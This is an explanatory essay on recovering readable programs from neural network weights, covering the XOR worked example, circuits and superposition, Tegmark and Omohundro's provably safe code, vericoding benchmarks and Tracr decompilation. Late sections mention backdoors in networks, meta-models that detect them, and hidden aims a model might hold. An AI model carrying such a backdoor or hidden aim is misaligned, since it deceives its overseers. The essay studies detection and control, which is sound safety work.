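# Recovering Readable, Runnable Programs from the Weights of Neural Networks

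## What recovering a program from a neural network means

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates by multiplying, adding and comparing numbers. Some of these numbers come from the input. Training sets the rest, which run to billions in a large language model, by automatically adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers design the network's layout and the training process, but they don't choose the trained numbers individually. As a result, there is no written account of how the network gets from an input to an output, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that even the developers almost never have one.

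Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the account afterwards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the informal program text that programmers write for one another. Recovering a program goes further, because a computer should be able to run the result and a person should be able to check it. In general, the field is still some way from this. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws.

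### Weights, neurons and activations

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron, or unit. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The output is the neuron's activation. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

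Training sets the weights and biases (together the parameters, or "weights" for short), which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with each input. The weights are roughly like a program's source code, and the activations are like the values its variables take during one run.

### A network small enough to read

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two bits and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A purely linear model cannot compute it. The best linear fit to the four cases outputs 0.5 for all of them, as *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), works out. A single ReLU neuron also fails, by a lemma in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026). Two "hidden" neurons between input and output are enough, and the textbook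 gives these:

```
h1 = relu(x + y)
h2 = relu(x + y - 1)
output = h1 - 2*h2
```

If both inputs are 0, both activations are 0 and so is the output. If exactly one input is 1, then h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, then h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

When the inputs are bits, h1 counts the ones and h2 computes the logical operation AND. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) uses this way of computing AND to build whole circuits out of ReLU neurons. The mechanism here is to count the ones and subtract two if both inputs are 1. A mechanism in this sense is a part of a network's computation that does an identifiable job and can be described separately from the rest. Someone who had read this mechanism off the weights might reasonably write down the program "return x XOR y" and stop.

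But the network accepts any two numbers, while XOR is defined only for 0 and 1. The table also includes inputs beyond the four bit pairs, and its last column adds a second function, |x − y|, which equals XOR on bits.

| x | y | h1 | h2 | Network's output | XOR | \|x − y\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
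| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | undefined | 0.25 |

A different program covers all these rows. Both hidden neurons depend only on the sum s = x + y, and working through the cases gives a three-branch rule: the output is 0 when s is at most 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is greater than 1. This rule agrees with the network on every pair of real numbers. "XOR" and the three-branch rule are both correct recoveries from the same nine weights and biases, but on different sets of inputs. Faithfulness, the agreement between a recovered mechanism and the network's own computation, therefore means little unless the inputs are specified.

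Training can arrive at either the textbook's solution or one that computes |x − y|, the function in the last column. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) builds a network for |x − y| from two hidden neurons, relu(x − y) and relu(y − x). *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) trained networks with two hidden neurons on the four corner cases, then tested them at (0.75, 0.5). One returned 0.25 and another returned 0.75, as in the bottom row of the table. In the network that returned 0.75, one hidden neuron had two weights of 1.1426 and a bias of −1.1426, which is the textbook's AND neuron times a constant. Inspecting the weights immediately distinguishes the two networks, which no test on bits could do.

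Reading a network's weights is rarely this easy. According to the textbook chapter, training would usually not find clean whole-number weights like the ones above, and the networks of practical interest are far larger.

### Transformers

Language models combine the same ingredients in an arrangement called the transformer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses an embedding table to convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes this vector's path through the model as a residual stream. Each position in the text has one running vector, and every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output to it.

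Two kinds of layers alternate along the stream. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", an attention layer can bring information from "chicken" and "road" to the vector at "it" by supplying a weighted mixture of the vectors at earlier positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. One group of a head's weights determines where the head attends, and the other determines what it adds to the stream. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) points out that multiplying these weight matrices together can show how heads in different layers work together, without running the model.

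The other kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which handles each position separately. It has the same form as the XOR network, with one layer of hidden neurons between input and output, but it is much wider. Each MLP in the original transformer takes in and outputs vectors of 512 numbers and has 2,048 hidden neurons. Models stack 12 to 96 or more pairs of attention and MLP layers. An unembedding matrix then converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

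### Circuits, ablation and superposition

Researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of a transformer's parts and connections that suffices for one behaviour, rather than trying to explain the whole transformer at once. A standard method is ablation, which means removing a part, or fixing its activation at a neutral value, and checking whether the output changes. Fixing h2 at zero in the XOR network changes the four outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last is wrong, which shows that h2 supplies the correction when both inputs are 1. The choice of neutral value matters. Fixing h2 at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, changes the outputs to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. All four are wrong, so it is harder to tell what h2 does.

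Larger networks pose a worse obstacle. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and Bereska and Gavves explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Naming neurons one at a time, which worked for h1 and h2, then yields muddled names. The leading hypothesis for why this happens is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The network can therefore represent many more features, with some interference between them.

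### How many correct answers are there?

Matching outputs on a set of inputs is the weakest test of a recovered mechanism. A stronger test changes something inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the program, and checks whether the outputs still match. For example, two programs for the XOR network, "the count of ones, minus twice AND" and "OR, but not AND", agree on all four bit pairs. If the inputs are 1 and 0 and h2 is forced to 1, the network outputs 1 − 2 = −1. When the AND term in each program is forced to 1, the first program also gives −1, but the second gives 0. The second program therefore computes XOR correctly, but in a different way from this network.

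Even interventions may leave many candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every circuit in it. Eighty-five circuits had a circuit error of zero, meaning they agreed with the full network on every input. On average, each of these had 535.8 different readings of its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could sit. They found 159 placements that passed the intervention test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

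These are toy networks, and they allow so many readings partly because they have more neurons than XOR needs. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once allowed fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that a pragmatic user may be content with any explanation that predicts and controls the network. That seems right for questions about outputs, since every program that is faithful on the relevant inputs will give the same answer. But it is not enough for questions about method, because two explanations with perfect scores may differ on whether the model works out some intermediate fact on the way to its answer.

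### Recovering, running and auditing

Claims to have "recovered a program" conflate three achievements that don't always occur together: recovering a mechanism, having a version of it that runs without the original network, and being able to audit it, which means establishing whether the model has or lacks a stated property.

Much circuit research describes a mechanism without producing a program that runs on its own. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, that finishes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their diagram of attention heads and the connections between them describes the mechanism, but it can't be run. To get an output from the circuit, one has to load GPT-2 small and ablate everything else. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) add in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms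 by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that circuits are usually specific to inputs of one length and one template, and do not directly yield an algorithm that works at other lengths.

Making the program run without the original network is the easy part if the program can be any length. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network exactly equals some decision tree with a simple linear formula at the end of each branch. For the XOR network, that tree is the three-branch rule. But such trees can get very large. Lee and Jaakkola's *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that M neurons in a related family of networks can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so thirty neurons can represent one with more than a billion.

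An exact translation of a transformer can also be unreadable. Huang and colleagues prove that a GPT-2-type transformer with linear normalisation steps has an exact equivalent in a small programming language whose operations mirror the transformer's own. Their construction begins with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. In each layer, every attention head makes a new copy of every variable so far, and the MLP adds one more. For a model with GPT-2 small's twelve layers of twelve heads, the program has about 49 trillion variables. Given a large enough computer, it would run and agree with the original on every input, but it would be harder to read than the weights. Huang and colleagues therefore start from the exact translation and prune it.

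Suppose an audit must check that the XOR network never outputs a negative number. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, their sum s lies between 0 and 2, and the three-branch rule shows that the output cannot fall below zero. If s exceeds 2, the rule gives 2 − s, which is negative; with both inputs at 2, the output is −2. An auditor could not determine whether the property holds from the program "XOR" alone, and a million tests on inputs between 0 and 1 would all pass without exposing the failure.

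A short program that runs can still be a poor basis for an audit if its agreement with the network is only statistical. Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which program and model make the same prediction at every position that counts, and call a decompilation faithful at 90 per cent or more. This threshold is sensible for identifying the algorithm a model mostly uses, but auditors often look for rare behaviours, which could fall entirely within the remaining tenth of inputs. Human attention also limits audits, even when each piece is clear, because interpretability methods "produce far more to inspect than anyone can read" (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026).

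### Imitating outputs and describing activations

Fitting a simpler model to a network's outputs does not recover the network's mechanism. The simpler model runs by itself and may be short and accurate, but it doesn't show how the network works. For example, |x − y| matches the textbook network exactly on bits but is off by 2 at the point (2, 0), and testing it only on bits would not reveal the error. Mueller (2026), in the lecture *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, uses a classifier of film reviews to show that correct outputs on obvious cases can come from a mechanism nobody would accept on seeing it. The classifier correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, but it relies on a list of keywords, such as "great" for positive and "bad" for negative. It would therefore label "not bad at all" negative.

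The other activity is to describe what a network's activations represent, usually with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts whether some concept is present. Probes are useful, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that they detect correlations, not causes. In the XOR network, for example, a probe that checks whether h1 exceeds 1.5 detects "both inputs are 1" without error, but the network uses h2, not h1, to correct its output for that case. Ablating h2 changes the output for that case from 0 to 2, while the probe still scores 100 per cent.

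Probes also need activations, which come from running the network on chosen inputs, so they miss any computation those inputs don't trigger. The weights define the computation for all inputs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) calls working from weights alone "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". In practice, most methods use both, with activations to suggest what a part does and weights or interventions to confirm it.

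### Kinds of evidence

The evidence in work on recovering programs varies greatly in strength. Proposals supported only by argument, such as the aspiration to reverse-compile an entire model into readable code, can clarify what success would require, but they contain no measurements. Experiments on small networks do contain measurements, and in some the correct program is known because the experimenters wrote it, compiled it into weights and then tried to recover it. These experiments can prove that a method works on some small networks, but not that it works on a network a million times larger.

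Some researchers instead train networks under constraints that make them readable. Their results show how much performance is lost in exchange for readability, but they explain a newly trained network rather than one that a company had already deployed. Other researchers decompose ordinary language models, the kind that companies deploy. Some split up the weights, and others replace layers with transcoders, which are second networks trained to imitate a layer using few active features at a time. The best test of a decomposition is how much of the model's behaviour remains when the pieces replace the original. Language models could do much of the work of reading weights, but their interpretations are hypotheses until someone tests them.

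Only proofs can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody thought to try. Audits give an investigator a model with a hidden property and test whether a recovered mechanism helps to find it.

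## Proposals to extract what a network knows and run that instead

Most interpretability research assumes that people will use the network and that a recovered mechanism helps to check it. Under some proposals, people would instead train a network to translate, diagnose or plan, put what it learned into a form they can inspect, and deploy only that version.

### Reverse compilation and microscope AI

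*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the position of Chris Olah, an early leader in mechanistic interpretability who then ran the Clarity team at OpenAI. Hubinger wrote the post after long discussions with Olah, but it is Hubinger's interpretation and may not match Olah's beliefs at every point.

A compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Olah imagines the reverse for neural networks, a process that turns a trained network into code that people can understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the whole network, whereas much interpretability work only approximates what a network does in particular cases.

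This approach works only if networks learn meaningful features and people who put in enough effort can understand all of them, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. Superposition makes the second condition harder to meet, because inspecting every neuron may not reveal every feature. The effort must also stay manageable as models improve. Olah guesses that very simple models are easy to read, that somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and that concepts then become crisper as models improve, up to about human level. Beyond that, he guesses, concepts stay crisp but become alien to people. He cites the image classifier InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, but this is weak evidence for a trend that would have to continue up to human-level AI.

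"Microscope AI" is a proposal to use the knowledge people find inside a network instead of the network's outputs. Developers would train a predictive model on a body of data, never let it act in the world, and inspect it to find out what it had learned. People, or some automated process, would then act on those findings. Applied to Google Translate, for example, this approach would give users the system's implicit knowledge of language rather than translations. The findings wouldn't need to form a runnable program, because an insight that a person can understand is enough. Researchers have since looked for such insights in chess and biology models.

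### Code that carries a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, ask for more than readable code. They rely on formal verification, in which someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it on every permitted input. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998, packages a program with its proof so that whoever runs the program can check the proof first. The argument goes roughly as follows:

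1. No system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.
2. Proofs are hard to find but cheap to check. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python.
3. Finding a proof is a search problem, and AI is getting good at such problems, so it will soon be able to supply proofs for large programs.
4. Neural networks are better than other methods at learning. Once training ends, though, a network is only one way among many to organise a parallel computation, and ordinary software could do the same job as efficiently.
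5. People should therefore use AI to discover algorithms, turn these into proof-carrying code, and build hardware that refuses to run anything else.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. The fourth premise is meant to show that little is lost by deploying something else. Training can improve a network in small steps because its output changes smoothly with its weights, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. This smoothness helps during learning but doesn't matter when running the result.

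They also argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect a proof short enough for anyone to find. A true property of a finite machine always has a proof, if only a check of every state, but a memory of *n* bits has 2^*n* states. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the machine is unsafe.

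There are two ways to get from a network to code. A language model could write down what it knows, although Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this might take human-level intelligence, in which case the method would arrive too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the trained weights, an approach they call artificial neuroscience. Tegmark (2023) described a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, learned to add binary numbers, and an automated procedure turned it into a Python program. Tegmark's team then moved the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, which may still make mistakes on numbers longer than anyone has tested. Tegmark's group later built the program-synthesis system MIPS to extract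 programs for many more tasks.

### Having the network write the code

Two years later, in a second talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) emphasized models that write the code themselves. A person writes the specification, an AI system writes both the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof. Tegmark calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from an informal request and the code may have bugs. Tegmark compares this to a scientist inventing an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station: people would ask for the code and verify it rather than have the scientist steer the rocket.

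Tegmark reported success rates of 82 per cent with Dafny, 44 per cent with Rust and 27 per cent with Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of these figures, which come from testing nine language models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language. A task counts as solved if any model solved it, so single models have rates a good deal lower.

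| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The talk also mentioned a rise from 68 to 96 per cent in one year on an easier task, proving that existing Dafny programs meet their specifications. The later figure again combines results from several models, and the best result from a single model rose from 68 to 89 per cent.

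Newer systems do better. On the same set of 782 Dafny programs, the single system in Breen, Letson and colleagues' *AxDafny* (2026) verified 725, or 92.7 per cent. The tasks in the vericoding benchmark typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, so Ye, Lou and colleagues' *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects, each with several interdependent modules. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. Most of the remaining specifications needed facts that hold across a whole project, which the agents failed to find. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries that people already use. The third premise, that AI will supply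 the proofs, is therefore well supported so far.

However, vericoding checks only the model's outputs, not its weights. A person supplies the specification, the model writes the program and proof, and a checker verifies them. The advantage is that nobody has to trust or understand the model that wrote the code, but even a perfect result gives no information about the model's weights. If a language model writes a verified program for XOR, the proof doesn't show whether the model itself computes XOR by counting ones, looking up a table or some other method, or what it would do on inputs outside the specification. Nor does it show whether the weights contain knowledge that the program leaves out, or whether the model has a hidden aim.

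The program may not use the method the model would otherwise choose. Ye and colleagues found five runs in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. To learn about the network itself, an auditor still needs a method that starts from its weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for example, is trying to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure.

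### Who writes the specification?

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing important is missing. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, for example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

A specification is sometimes much simpler than the program that meets it. One task in the vericoding benchmark asks for a function that adds two strings of bits. The specification requires the output to be a valid string of bits that encodes the sum of the two input numbers. The program also has to handle carrying, which isn't in the specification. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, asks how anyone could prove that an extracted program adds correctly without already knowing the add function, but accepts that saying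 what is correct usually takes less space than saying how to compute it. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes another case, file compression, where compressing and then decompressing any file must return the original.

Mayer's more serious objection is that formal proofs are hard to connect to the real world. Nobody knows how to state formally that a program must not kill people, or even how to refer to a person in a specification. A simple property can also fail, despite being proved, if the real system differs from the model the proof assumes. In Mayer's example, a program carries a proof that it will stop within a day, but it exploits a bug in Linux, rewrites itself and keeps running. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer by verifying the operating system and the hardware too. But each added layer needs its own accurate model, and something always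 remains outside what has been verified.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's proofs cover only 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled processor and operating system. They establish that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This is very useful for security, but it doesn't rule out wrong answers.

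Even a short program can pass verification and still be wrong if its specification is weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

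Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another group's pipeline and ran it on a set of simple coding tasks to measure how often programs pass verification with little proved about them. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of these, 94.7 per cent had no stated guarantee about their output, and only 1.9 per cent had a guarantee that referred to a definition in the specification. The pipeline's example prompt contained no such guarantee, so the fault lies in reporting acceptance as correctness, not in the verifier. The researchers' own pipeline requires guarantees to refer to the specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two sets of Rust problems. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poorly translated from their source.

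In the post *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling as proofs become easier to produce. They wrote it for a company that sells verification services and has an interest in making this claim, but the measurements support it.

### Skills without a short program

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that machine-learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. These skills are the most worth extracting, but nobody can write a full specification for them; a good translation, for example, has no formal definition.

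Such a skill might have a compact program that nobody has found yet, or it might consist of a vast number of small regularities, each useful in a few cases, with no short program behind them. Binary addition doesn't help settle which is true, because everyone already knew that a short program for it existed. Tegmark replied in 2023 that most of the parameters in a large language model store facts, not algorithms. If engineers could move the facts into a database, only the small part containing algorithms would need proofs. This is plausible for capital cities, but less so for judging whether a sentence sounds rude, where the many remembered cases may be most of the skill.

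Proofs could still rule out narrow harms. Without defining a good translation, an engineer might prove that a translation program never sends data over the internet. But the engineer could prove the same thing about a secure container running the original network, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves allow inscrutable AI systems to recommend actions if each action comes with a safety proof. For skills like translation, extraction therefore needs to offer a benefit that a secure container doesn't.

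In the 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge that can be extracted. In his account, cats can't code at all, people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and a network close to superintelligence should be very good at exporting its knowledge as provably safe code. If he is right, control would get easier as models improve, which would be a reason for hope even if only a human-level system could describe its own skills.

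The comparison with cats and people is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the extractable fraction of a network's knowledge grows with intelligence. A more intelligent network can write down more, but it also knows more. If its total knowledge grows tenfold and the part it can export grows fivefold, the extractable fraction halves. Rising vericoding scores don't show this either, because they measure how often models meet specifications that someone else wrote. A better test would ask increasingly capable models to write a program for a task they each perform well, and compare each program's score with the model's own. If the conjecture is true and Olah is right to expect alien concepts, a very capable network could export a great deal of code that people can check but not understand.

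### Auditing code that is too long to read

At 200 lines an hour, a team of 75 working full time could read the 30 million lines of a program the size of the Linux kernel in about a year. They might still not understand how its parts work together, and they would have to start again with every new model. Hubinger hopes that human overseers with enough AI assistance could keep up, even past the point where Olah expects concepts to become alien.

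Tegmark replies that nobody needs to read the code or the proof, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. This works when the auditor has a definite property to check. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs for the 123 libraries run to 180 million lines, and they are useful even if nobody reads them. But an auditor looking for behaviour that nobody has thought to forbid has no definite property to check, and neither does someone using the network as a microscope to learn something new. Both still have to read the code, or have another system read it for them.

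Relying on the checker seems reasonable, with some caution. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that hallucinations in proofs written by language models don't matter, because a small, verified checker will reject the invalid proofs. The 300-line program in Tegmark's talk checks Metamath proofs, but Dafny, the source of the 82 per cent figure, depends on a far larger automatic solver. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false statement, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run further tests on AI-written Lean code before believing what it appears to prove. Programmers can fix such bugs once for everyone. A weak specification is probably the greater danger, because even a checker that works perfectly won't warn anyone about it.

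### The cost of leaving the network undeployed

Olah generally agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents (AI systems that take actions themselves), so he places more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. Hubinger adds that a leading group of developers with a large enough head start might manage with microscopes for quite some time. The difficulty in both cases is that someone else can deploy the network itself.

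Tegmark and Omohundro argue that performance need not suffer, since a network has no special advantage once a good algorithm is known. That is true if the network has learned something like binary addition. For a messier skill, it is unclear whether the algorithm exists in any better form than the weights. An exact translation, like the one Huang and colleagues start from, would preserve the network's performance but also its complexity, while a shorter program would be easier to verify but might leave out part of the skill. Ye and colleagues found a mild version of this trade-off in ordinary software, where agents gave up efficiency for easier proofs.

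The proposal therefore relies on rules as well as technology. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only code that comes with a proof of compliance, and they argue that human survival would justify spending perhaps trillions of dollars. Tegmark said in 2023 that artificial general intelligence should be illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug whose side effects nobody has measured. Such rules could remove the competitive pressure if they applied to every major developer and chip maker, but they would not make up for anything the extracted programs could not do.

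### What argument can settle

Some of these claims follow from reasoning alone. A valid proof guarantees the property it states, whoever or whatever wrote it, and a procedure that never examines the weights cannot by itself show how the network works. The open questions are mostly how long a faithful program would be, how much of the network's skill would survive the translation, and how both would change as networks grow. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that researchers start measuring this by training a network on example inputs and outputs of a known algorithm, such as the sorting method Quicksort, and then trying to recover that algorithm or an equivalent one from the network.

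## Recovering code from compiled and recurrent networks

The experiment that Tegmark and Omohundro propose needs a network whose algorithm researchers already know. They can write a program and translate it into weights, which gives them an exact program to compare with the recovered one. Or they can train a network on a task with a familiar solution, such as binary addition, and see whether an automatic method finds that solution in the weights. Both kinds of experiment date from 2023 and 2024 and succeeded on very small networks.

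### Compiling a program into a transformer

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match what a transformer can do. Each variable holds one value per position in the input. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. To move information between positions, a program uses `select` to mark which positions to read from and `aggregate` to average the values found there, which is roughly the job of an attention head. This program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

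```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns such programs into the weights of a working transformer. It proceeds in six steps:

1. Trace the program into a graph with one node per operation.
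2. Work out every value that each variable could take, given the vocabulary and the maximum input length.
3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP block, often a plain lookup table, and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each variable exists before another block needs it.
5. Give every variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserve them for that variable throughout the network.
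6. Write out the weight matrices.

The residual stream for the program above has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. No two variables share a dimension, so anyone with the compiler's labels can read each variable directly.

### Training a network to reverse the compiler

A conventional program could undo these steps exactly, but Baker (2023) points out in *Inverse Tracr* that it would work only on Tracr's own output. Baker hoped that a learned method would generalise better, and trained a 774-million-parameter meta-model (a network that takes another network's weights as input) to produce RASP programs from their compiled weights. The training data came from about 900,000 random programs of up to 15 lines, each paired with its compiled weights.

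On programs kept out of training, the meta-model predicted 73 per cent of tokens correctly but only 0.4 per cent of whole programs. The second figure somewhat understates its accuracy because Baker compared programs line by line. A single missing line made every later line count as wrong, and a program that did the same thing in a different way got no credit. Many errors involved elementwise operations. When Tracr merges two such operations into one MLP, the meta-model often outputs only one.

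Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, gave credit for functionally equivalent programs, meaning those that mapped inputs to outputs in the same way as the original. They trained on about 533,000 pairs, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler adapts the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, reading each weight matrix as one token and writing the program piece by piece. On 1,000 new programs, 26 per cent of its outputs matched the original exactly, 91 per cent compiled, and 73 per cent were functionally equivalent. This last figure is not comparable with Baker's 73 per cent, which counts tokens.

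Part of the improvement may come from writing the program piece by piece. When Thurnherr and Riesen gave their decompiler the beginning of the correct program instead of its own earlier output, equivalence fell to 41 per cent. They suggest that a decompiler can stay consistent with its own earlier lines when it is given them. Baker's meta-model produced the whole program at once, so it had no earlier lines to work from.

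In one equivalent pair, the original program applied abs(x) where the decompiled one had "x if x > 0, else 0". These functions differ only on negative numbers, and here x is a count, so the decompiled program is correct for every input the network can receive. Reusing that line elsewhere could give wrong results if x can be negative.

The test was probably easier than it looks. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, and about 5 per cent were exact duplicates. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so the training data probably included some of the test programs and, for many others, a different program that computes the same function.

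Two practical problems remain even for compiled networks. The decompiler has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. At that ratio, a model with a billion parameters would need a decompiler with a trillion. The RASP code is also hard to read, and Thurnherr and Riesen admit that a person may need minutes to work out what a program of 5 to 12 lines does.

They suggest that a decompiler could look for particular features, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that make a network misbehave), instead of reproducing all the code. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, by Langosco, Alex and colleagues, had already done this for image classifiers. Their meta-model, trained on about 4,000 clean and backdoored networks, detected backdoors with more than 99 per cent accuracy. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* reports that the same group also used meta-models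 to generate RASP code from Tracr's networks. A yes-or-no answer is much easier to learn than a program, but it doesn't tell an auditor how the backdoor works.

### Why learned weights are harder

Compiled weights are mostly zeros, arranged in regular patterns, whereas trained weights are usually dense and have no visible order. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that RASP's discrete values and all-or-nothing attention require Tracr to reserve a direction for each variable, at right angles to the others. A trained network doesn't have this constraint and can store variables in superposition.

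Lindner and colleagues tested an intermediate case by keeping the compiled blocks fixed and training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x"-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8 dimensions, it discarded irrelevant tokens, mostly gave separate dimensions to the important variables, and stored the position markers in overlapping directions.

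A sorting network gave a more worrying result. After compression it sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled network marks each token's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number. Even this small amount of training had changed the method, so the source program was no longer an exact reference for checking recovered code.

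Baker repeated the decompilation on compressed networks, then on networks with the same layout whose weights were all trained from scratch to imitate a compiled network.

| Networks to decompile | Networks in the data set | Tokens correct | Whole programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| Compiled, then compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 0.3% |
| All weights trained | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0.0% |

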